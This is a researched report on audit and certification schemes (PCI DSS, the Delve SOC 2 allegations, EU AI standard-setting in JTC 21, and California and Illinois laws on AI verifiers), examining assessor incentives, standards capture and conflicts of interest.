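In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessors to explain how they worked. They included PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant, SecurityMetrics and Verizon, but not Trustwave. The FTC asked about bidding and staffing (Data Protection Report, *FTC orders PCI DSS compliance reports*, 2016) and about how the firms handled conflicts between assessments and the other services they sold (Veltsos, 2016). It also asked for the number of assessments each firm did, the share of clients it found compliant, its revenue from the work and at least two assessments from 2015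 (Alston & Bird, *FTC announces study of PCI DSS assessment companies*).

The share of clients that pass would be useful to every buyer of assurance. If one QSA passes 99% of its clients and another passes 80%, the first may have better clients or lower standards, but an outsider would at least know which QSAs to examine. It is unclear whether the FTC ever published findings from the inquiry. The FTC had its own reason to want answers, because it was relying on PCI audits itself. Francis points out that its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham required compliance with PCI DSS and annual independent audits to confirm it.

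### What the card industry got right

PCI DSS gives shops, processors and banks around the world the same minimum protections. Before the council existed, each card brand had its own programme, and Merrick had to assume that a processor that met Visa's rules would also meet MasterCard's. Verizon argued in its first compliance report that following the standard dramatically reduces breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010). Verizon sells the assessments, but its logging figures are consistent with that claim.

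The relying parties in this system can also make demands. Merrick would not let CardSystems process payments without a certificate, and it had a strong reason to care because Visa's rules would charge Merrick for a theft. The judge in the Heartland case noted that Heartland needed approval from Trustwave or another approved firm to stay in business, so he doubted Trustwave's suggestion that Heartland would have ignored its advice. Few buyers of AI agents have that much power over the seller.

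The council has also kept revising the standard as attacks change. Many online shops load scripts from other companies on their payment pages, and thieves learned to alter those scripts to copy card numbers as customers type them. A company could encrypt its databases and still lose card numbers this way. Version 4 of PCI DSS, which replaced the previous version in March 2024, requires companies to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages.

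### Three lessons for other schemes

Severe penalties made companies buy assessments, but the assessors largely avoided them. Merrick paid millions, Heartland's losses far exceeded its $30 million of insurance, and Trustwave argued that its liability was limited to its fees. A government or group of insurers that copied the card brands' penalties for AI would probably create plenty of demand for certificates, but it might not get careful audits. A developer facing a large fine for having no certificate has a strong reason to find a verifier that will give it one.

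PCI's record also suggests that annual certificates are a poor fit for systems that change all year. Many companies fell out of compliance between reviews, even though card networks change slowly compared with AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model in an afternoon. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are an improvement, provided that buyers can see the results and a failed test has consequences. Verizon's interim checks also show the value of publishing how many certified companies would fail an unannounced or early check. That number would make any AI scheme look bad, which is a reason for someone other than the scheme owner to collect it.

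After a large theft in the card industry, forensic investigators reconstruct how it happened, a practice that AI assurance has barely begun to adopt. Visa used the Heartland investigation to decide who should pay, but the same evidence could show whether the standard lacked a necessary control, the assessor missed a problem or the company let its protections lapse. Each problem needs a different fix. To distinguish among them, an AI scheme would need investigators with no stake in the standard, and it would have to make verifiers keep their test records for more than three years.

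## What went wrong with SOC 2 reports?

A software company's customers ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy, but nobody can punish the company for lacking one, as Visa could by keeping a payment processor off its network. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes New York billboards that a seller of compliance software bought to warn start-ups about that request. In March 2026, anonymous customers of Delve, another seller of such software, accused it of writing hundreds of SOC 2 reports itself and having accountants sign them without checking them. Delve denies this.

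### Who writes which part of the report?

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, introduced SOC reports in 2011. Its criteria for SOC 2 fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. A company such as Larkfield decides which categories its report will cover. To meet the criteria, it chooses its own controls, such as cutting off employees' access when they leave.

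In a Type I report, the accountant's opinion covers the design of the controls on one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which was three months for many of Delve's customers.

DeepDelver (2026), who made the accusations in the post *Delve*, explains who should write each part of a report. The accountant writes the opinion at the front. The company being audited writes a description, and its management signs a statement that the description is accurate. The longest part lists the company's controls, with the accountant's test of each and the result. Buyers need an accountant for the opinion and the tests, but Delve allegedly wrote both.

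Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a clean SOC 2 opinion gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit but is not a certification. The auditors behind two clean reports may have tested quite different things. Larkfield's report might cover only security, while a competitor's covers all five categories with twice as many controls. Accountants also can't test some controls unless something triggers them. If Larkfield had no security incident during the period, its auditor can only note that nobody had to use the incident plan.

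### Who checks the accountants?

State law reserves SOC 2 work for licensed accountants, and a client or competitor can report poor work to the state's accountancy board. Firms that do this work must also undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines some of their engagements and their quality-control system. The reviewer gives a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. A firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols, and later ones roughly every three years. A new firm that signs ten reports a week could therefore issue 780 before its first review is due.

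In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) looked up the reviews of 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. A clean pass was published for 193 firms, and another 31 had completed a review but kept the result private, which the rules allow. Seven had passed with deficiencies, four had failed, nine had never had a review, and 17 had reviews more than three years old, including one from over 13 years ago.

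Rubbinaccio found some of the firms by searching published review documents, which misses firms that hide theirs, so the true share of firms that hide their reviews is probably higher. Across all 24,041 accounting firms in the AICPA's public database, 54% hide their results. Rubbinaccio's employer, Secureframe, sells compliance software and advertises that it checks its partner auditors' reviews, but anyone can look up the same records.

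### How software changed the market

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit used to involve collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software can gather much of this evidence automatically from a company's systems, which helps honest companies and auditors. But most software vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, describes how some vendors have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations, and send them clients. Some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours.

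DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve shows how far prices fell. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $13,000, insisting that it would lose money below that. When DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor, Delve dropped the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts). If all the money had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors. DeepDelver says their company got an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

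The February article quotes accountants who had already seen the result. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from some sellers would differ only in the client's logo. These accountants work for firms that charge more and want to keep their clients, and they fear that software vendors will move into financial audits next. But O'Brien's description closely matches what DeepDelver published a month later.

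In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) listed contracts between auditors and software vendors that may breach the AICPA's ethics code. These include contracts that let the vendor set the audit fee or deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor also can't let a vendor promise clients a "clean audit" on the auditor's behalf.

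Referrals are on the same list and may be the biggest problem. An auditor with 500 equal clients has little reason to fear losing one. But if a single software vendor refers all 500 and can send them elsewhere, the auditor depends on that vendor as much as it would on an only client, and reputation alone won't keep it honest unless dishonesty is certain to be exposed.

### The leak and the accusations

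Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. It went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of about $300 million.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email alleging that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Kaushik confirmed the leak a few days later but assured clients that their reports were still valid. In the email that DeepDelver reproduces, he blamed human error and called the linked documents drafts.

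DeepDelver, an employee at one of those clients, compared notes with people at other clients and published the accusations on 18 March 2026. DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files for sentences from the section where each company describes its own security. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492.

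Later accounts often overstated how similar the reports were. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, wrote that 493 of them were nearly identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) more carefully described nearly identical standard language in 493 reports. Reports that share standard language can still differ elsewhere. DeepDelver does say that most of the reports differed only in the company's name and details, a short description, a signature and two diagrams. The files also included some of Delve's own trial runs, one of them for a company called "g", so the 494 reports don't represent 494 clients.

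### What the 259 Type II reports contained

Shared descriptions alone don't prove much, because software vendors offer their clients standard controls and wording. The auditors' identical results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor supposedly could not test how the company handled security incidents because the company had not had any, and the sentence stating this was missing the same verb every time.

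DeepDelver accepts that a few hundred companies might have gone three months without an incident. But the same reports stated that none of the companies had lost a customer or made significant changes to key staff. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the probability that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000. For a control on cyber insurance, every report gave a result about security incidents, which looks like a copying error.

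Some drafts contained a clean opinion and a full set of test results while the client's description, diagram and signature were still missing. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, doesn't directly address this. It says that Delve gives the customer a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. On this account, the results in the drafts were only placeholders.

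Whether the auditors changed anything is therefore crucial. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for Ziina, one of Delve's clients, and found that the final version added only a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. An auditor could have checked everything and found nothing to correct, but one who had read the Type II reports would presumably have added the missing verb.

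One company did write its own detailed description. Duos Edge, whose parent company trades on Nasdaq, stated that its audit covered all five SOC 2 categories. DeepDelver found tests only for security, and these were the same as in everyone else's reports.

### Who signed them?

DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients had gone to one of two linked firms over the previous six months, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. Delve called its auditors American, but DeepDelver alleges that both firms operated from India and had little more than mailboxes and borrowed addresses in the United States. Delve's platform named the same person as auditor for both standards. A draft with the cover of a third firm, Accorian, carried Accorp's licence number. DeepDelver also says that a director of Gradient offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000, but didn't publish the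 messages.

The serious allegation is that no licensed accountant tested the controls; auditing from India is not itself a problem. Delve answered that its clients could choose any auditor, and that the firms in its network were independent, established and also used by other platforms. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, Scape, a Delve client, described Accorp as peer-reviewed by the AICPA but announced a new review by another firm. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy. That denial is hard to reconcile with the spreadsheet, which was named "Ongoing Accorp audits".

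### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve soon offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. It also said its staff would now communicate with auditors in channels that clients could see. On 3 April the founders released a video calling the posts a cyberattack and a smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. In December he had blamed human error for the leak and told clients that no outsider had got into Delve's platform. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither affects whether the audits were genuine.

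Kaushik also apologised for growing too fast and falling short of Delve's own standards. He said Delve had removed some audit firms from its network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Delve still denies faking evidence or signing reports, and compares itself to tax preparation software, according to Infinity Compliance (2026).

By 4 April Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar called "parting ways". Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, according to Villpress's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*.

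As of December 2026, no court, regulator, state board or accreditor is known to have made a public finding against Delve or its auditors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but the status of that case is unclear. The accusations therefore remain unproven, although the leaked texts are strong evidence that Delve generated auditors' conclusions from a template.

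The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. In May it told peer reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers should compare several of its reports, often about five. Under the guidance, reports fail professional standards if they contain identical tests, sample sizes and risk assessments because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews directly from June.

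This change would probably have caught the pattern in the Delve files, since comparing any two of the Type II reports would have revealed it. But it may not work for long, because a language model can write the same empty test in 259 different ways for almost nothing. Reviewers will also have to check whether the evidence behind each test exists.

### Fraud, thin audits and unread reports

Pawlicki said that most accounting firms do SOC 2 work properly. Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, also calls the Delve case extreme, but worries more about cheap audits that are genuine but barely test anything. He gives no figures, and he works for Coalfire, which competes with the cheap audit firms. Nobody knows how common such audits are, because SOC 2 has no equivalent of the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Peer reviewers read the auditor's file and don't retest the client's controls.

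An honest auditor can still produce a misleading report if a software vendor supplies much of the material. Lovable, which later obtained an AIUC-1 certificate, was a Delve client but used an established audit firm, Prescient. DeepDelver found that Prescient's tests were specific to Lovable. But the report contained the same board minutes that other clients received and Delve's standard description, which included security measures that Prescient had not tested. DeepDelver assumes that Delve misled Prescient. A buyer who read only the description would have believed that Lovable's audit covered more than it did.

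Many buyers don't read the SOC 2 reports they receive. Quite a few large customers of DeepDelver's company never looked at its report. Others asked for its penetration test and latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test, and its risk assessment was Delve's ready-made one, so it lost several deals. Buyers who ask for the underlying evidence can therefore catch a bad report.

Pawlicki said that a rubber-stamped report has "zero value". That is true for a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor is secure, but if the buyer files the report unread, the vendor makes the same sale with a $2,000 report as with a thorough one. This is why Chio, whose company sells software for checking vendors, argues that buyers should ask whether a vendor does what its SOC 2 report claims instead of asking whether it has one.

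Delve's clients were complicit as well as victims. DeepDelver admits that the client company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It also sent customers false answers generated by Delve's software, and kept quiet about them to win the deals. A client in that position has a strong reason not to expose its auditor.

Outsiders and unhappy customers exposed the problem, rather than the people whose job was to check the reports. The AICPA's magazine had published a general warning in February, but it named no vendor. The pattern was hard to see because SOC 2 reports are shared confidentially with a limited group of readers. Each buyer usually sees only its own vendors' reports and can't tell that hundreds of others contain the same results.

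Some of the evidence was public all along, on the "trust pages" where Delve's clients listed their security controls. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* reports that 321 of the 322 pages DeepDelver examined listed identical SOC 2 controls. This would have given an investor or accreditor a good reason to ask for the reports, though identical lists don't prove that an audit was fake.

### What SOC 2 leaves out about AI

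The retailer would learn little about how Larkfield's agent behaves from even a thorough SOC 2 report. None of the five categories specifically covers whether a model invents refund policies or whether a customer can talk it into breaking a rule. An auditor looking at security might check who can change the refund limit and whether someone approves each software update. Processing integrity comes closer, because a wrong refund is a processing error, but Larkfield can leave that category out of the audit.

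Auditors can partly fill the gap because companies choose their own controls. Larkfield could list a control requiring its staff to attack each new version of the agent before release. The auditor would check that the attacks took place and that someone reviewed the results, but wouldn't necessarily run any attacks or decide how many successful ones are too many.

Sampling ordinary transactions doesn't solve this either. If one refund in every 1,000 goes to a customer who manipulated the agent, an auditor who examines 25 refunds at random has only a 2.5% chance of seeing one of these. Even then, the auditor may not recognise it, because the log could show an ordinary refund below the approval limit.

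The alternative is to add a standard written for AI, as the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering does. The report then includes the results of attacks on the agent, but the retailer learns them only if its staff read it.

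## How can an open standard be captured?

Adding an AI standard to a SOC 2 report helps the retailer only if the standard contains the right requirements. An honest auditor who applies a weak standard will issue an accurate certificate that means very little, so a company may gain more by influencing the standard than by pressing its auditor. Capture means steering a standard, accreditor or verifier towards the interests of the companies it should be checking. Letting anyone join the drafting doesn't prevent capture, because participants usually cover their own costs, and those who can afford to often have employers with a stake in the result.

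The committee that drafts Europe's AI standards is a well-documented case. The EU's AI Act imposes general duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are filling in such details through their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Once the European Commission approves one of these "harmonised standards", a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Companies can also check most high-risk systems themselves, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), so an outside verifier may never get the chance to notice that a standard is weak.

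### Who sits on the European committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among them, while most of the European companies had one.

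However, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Only two months before that questionnaire, the European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards.

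Both counts could be right. Companies employed only 38% of the people the campaigners found, so the corporate majority depends on counting consultants as industry. The questionnaire may have counted some consultants as independents. The campaigners also missed many members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. In a committee of exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if the 78 people the campaigners found were the only ones, and 68% if everyone they missed also came from companies or consultancies.

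National standards bodies cast the votes, which matter more than headcounts. Some of these bodies publish who sits on their AI committees. In Britain, two of 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's committee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced nearly the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They have to present their national committee's agreed position, but they can choose which points to press.

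Much of this testimony is anonymous and comes from people unhappy with the process. The anonymity is partly due to the committee's code of conduct, under which participants should not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent.

### Starting from a company's own text

Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the campaigners that companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to follow.

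Suppose Larkfield offers its rule that an employee must approve every refund above £200, and the committee adopts the wording. Larkfield complies on the first day, but a rival that instead caps the total each customer can receive in a day has to rebuild its product. The rival's agent would stop a customer who asks for five refunds of £190 in one day, and Larkfield's might not. Larkfield may sincerely think its rule is the best one, since it is the rule its engineers know.

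The documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard also edited the corresponding work in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's standard for quality management. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company selling software that screens job applicants could weigh the harm of unfair rejections against its own lost profit.

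JTC 21 decided to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the European Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. If this was an attempt at capture, it failed, although the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. It also has an innocent explanation, because a company that sells worldwide saves money if one management standard satisfies every regulator.

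A scheme owner can also write its own products into the standard, as AIUC did with its quarterly tests. CEN and CENELEC have a different commercial interest because they sell standards. The European Commission argues that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm that business. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards, but Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21, so the Commission's own staff will assess the AI standards to avoid a conflict of interest.

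### Costs, delays and unpublished guidance

Four organisations represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups in European standard-setting, where they can speak but not vote. On average, the EU gives the trade unions' confederation €366,000 a year and the consumer body €1.37 million for all their standards work. The European Commission says that EU money mostly covers these organisations' costs, but accepts that long procedures still make it hard for them to take part. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Small players still have some influence, because the small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

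The cost of complying can also protect large firms. If a new requirement costs £100,000 a year, a company with sales of £100 million spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of £2 million spends 5%. A large company might therefore support an expensive requirement that does little for safety. In Europe, however, most complaints are that large companies want recommendations instead of requirements, because requirements cost them money too.

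AI standards are too new for there to be a clear case of established companies keeping an outdated one in place. The closest example is ISO's definition of risk. According to the expert who sat on both the international and European AI committees, nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until the Europeans needed it for a law. AIUC's quarterly updates avoid that kind of inertia, but they give outsiders less time to object, and small companies may struggle to keep up.

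Europe's first standards for the AI Act are late. The Commission wanted them in 2025. By February 2026 it had approved none, and it said it was concerned and might issue guidance to fill the gap. In June the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others start in August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and considers the changes largely cosmetic.

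Some people involved in JTC 21 suspect that large companies deliberately delayed its work to keep standard-setting at the international level, where they are stronger, though there is no proof of this. Whoever caused the delay, it benefits companies that dislike the new duties, while small companies that wanted to follow a ready-made standard still have to guess what the law requires.

Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want politically contested standards moved from these committees to the Commission, which would oversee them as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission has no plans to do this for AI unless the finished standards prove inadequate. Shifting the work to the Commission wouldn't end the lobbying. The Commission ran the process that produced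 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and independent academics chaired it, but Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups still found large technology companies had "structural advantages" in it. One of those groups was Corporate Europe Observatory, so the finding doesn't independently confirm that group's complaints about JTC 21. A broader reform may be coming, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, according to Adach (2026) in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

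Capture through unpublished audit guidance is the hardest kind to document. Suppose a standard tells Larkfield to test "regularly" against "realistic" attacks, and a private manual for auditors defines this as 500 attacks a quarter from a particular library. Anyone can read the standard, but the owner of the manual decides who passes, and the owner of the library gains customers. No such case has come to light in AI. AIUC-1 has a similar gap because there is no published procedure for failed tests. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes its guidance for auditors, which shows that secrecy isn't necessary. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also addresses the problem by calling for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

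### The same people on both sides

Rules about committees don't help much if everyone qualified to sit on them comes from the same few companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. It cites Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. Bogen and her co-authors say the two groups often share "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks, which could produce an ideological "monoculture".

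This charge doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious flaw in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given flaw 4% of the time. If they trained in the same place and overlook the same things, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. People who worry mainly about engineered viruses might test a model thoroughly for that risk and never check whether it treats job applicants fairly.

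Agreement among AI evaluators does not prove that a standard has been captured. Structural engineers also share a school of thought, and few people object because their bridges stay up. AI evaluators have much less feedback of that kind, since the disasters many of them worry about most have not happened. It is therefore difficult to tell whether they agree because they have studied the same evidence or because they belong to the same social circles.

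Careers and money connect the two sides more visibly, as AIUC's ties to Anthropic show. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. Similarly, if one foundation or investor funds the author of a standard, the firm that tests against it and the group that comments on drafts, three apparently separate opinions depend on the same funder. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access like that of employees. These evaluators should see more, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that they will come to work on the developers' terms.

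The usual defence of letting AI developers help write standards is that the work needs their expertise. The European Commission requires members of its own expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest, but it rejects applying those rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude every company that provides AI. That is a good argument for letting developers take part, but it does little to justify keeping their names secret, since publishing a list of members' employers would exclude nobody.

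Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and a verifier, are a milder safeguard, but their scope matters because so few people are qualified. Suppose 100 people can evaluate frontier models, and 40 of them left one of four developers in the past two years, ten from each. Barring all 40 from the work would leave 60. Barring them only from checking their former employer would leave 90 for any one audit, which seems acceptable. Evaluators should also have to wait before joining a developer they have checked.

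Limits on equity are easier to justify. An evaluator who owns $1 million of a developer's shares loses $100,000 if a bad report takes 10% off their value. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, in which case the evaluator should stay out of that company's audit. Former employees often keep shares long after they leave, so a cooling-off period can't replace a limit on equity.

Neither safeguard changes how people think. To address that, Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixed teams that include specialists in the setting where a system will operate, and sometimes people from the communities it affects. They also suggest that evaluators record their questions and methods before testing begins and explain any later changes. They point to forensic science, which developed safeguards because expertise and good intentions don't protect people from bias.

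### When verifiers write the rules

Verifiers have a commercial interest in rules that require outside checks, because such rules bring them customers. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, argue that independent verification organisations should assess the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that develop it. They may well be right, because a model that is safe in the laboratory can still do harm in a benefits office, but their proposal would also greatly enlarge the market for their kind of work. Specialists in catastrophic risks have the same incentive to put those risks at the centre of every audit.

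*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. Ball discloses a fellowship at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations. The fellowship doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it illustrates how verifiers and developers can want the same rule. Verifiers would get clients and developers would get legal protection, while someone injured by a misused model might lose the right to sue the developer without having agreed to it. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work very well to justify the loss of that right.

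The wording of a requirement partly shows whose interests it serves. "Show that attackers succeed less than 1% of the time" lets a company choose how to prove it, while "Hire an independent tester every quarter" makes the company buy testing. The second kind of requirement can still be justified, as Gujarat's back-checks showed, but whoever proposes it should have evidence that outsiders catch problems a company's own staff miss, and that testing four times a year catches more problems than testing twice.

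Kalkar and colleagues accept that many AI tools need no independent verification, and they would let lawmakers decide which ones do. This limit is useful because a firm that sells inspections shouldn't also decide who must have one.

### Signs that a process is really open

The first thing to look for is a list of the people involved, with their employers and, for consultants, their clients. JTC 21 does not publish one, and even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because the finished standards become part of EU law. She found no maladministration by the Commission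 when she closed the case on 25 November (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later her office announced, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), that she had asked for improvements.

A reader should also be able to find out who wrote the first draft, and which comments the committee rejected and why. JTC 21 is secretive, but its chair published an overview of several dozen pieces of work in progress, and anyone can comment on a finished draft before the national bodies vote. By then it is usually too late to change the basic approach.

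In an open standards process, outsiders should sometimes win. The decision not to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood is better evidence that JTC 21 is open than any statement about inclusiveness, because large companies wanted it adopted unchanged. The owner of any scheme should be able to name a requirement that is still in the text even though its biggest members or customers opposed it.

Another test is to give the published standard to a competent verifier with no connection to the scheme. If the verifier needs a private manual or an approved tool to decide whether Larkfield passes, part of the standard is closed. Where a requirement obliges Larkfield to buy a service, a further test is to count the firms that can supply it, leaving out those that helped write the requirement.

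## What do the new laws ask of AI verifiers?

Illinois and California passed laws on AI verifiers in 2026, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license some of them. These measures draw on the idea that a government can decide how safe an AI system must be and let private firms work out how to check it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, which compete for clients, and requires every covered company to buy oversight from one of them.

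The danger is a race to the bottom, in which companies choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure whether each regulator's clients meet the target and withdraw the regulator's licence if they don't. Dean Ball proposes a system of private governance in which developers that volunteer for certification get some protection from lawsuits. The government would audit the certifying bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers.

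Measuring outcomes works best for frequent harms. Suppose an AI disaster would happen once in 100 years on average under a strict regulator and once in 50 years under a lenient one. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 90% chance of having had no disaster, and the lenient one an 82% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records, so it would have to examine their methods instead. Ball's safeguard also depends on the government's willingness to use it. If one body had certified all the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate.

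None of the measures below follows either design closely.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who must be checked | Who approves the verifier | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Legal effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; rules due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | A state agency designates IVOs | The company being assessed | The audit is relevant in court but not conclusive |
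| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Nobody; the law regulates auditors | The same agency registers them | Normally the audited company | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody | The developer | The audit provisions offer no legal protection |
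| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House of Representatives | Large frontier developers; the largest also need an IVO | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs; nobody approves other auditors | The developer | No shield for the developer; IVOs get broad immunity |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In force; the Commission can evaluate models since August 2026 | Any provider the Commission decides to evaluate | The European Commission | The Commission | None |

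### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), although some commentary reports that SB 813 failed. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

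An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take into account, among other things, misleading reports, missing records and lapses in cybersecurity.

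An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out the payment by result that credit rating agencies relied on. But the company still chooses its IVO and can switch to another the next year, so even a flat fee leaves the IVO with a reason to be lenient. Market rates will also be hard to establish while the market barely exists.

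Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how many of its clients passed, a figure that would help buyers identify lenient IVOs.

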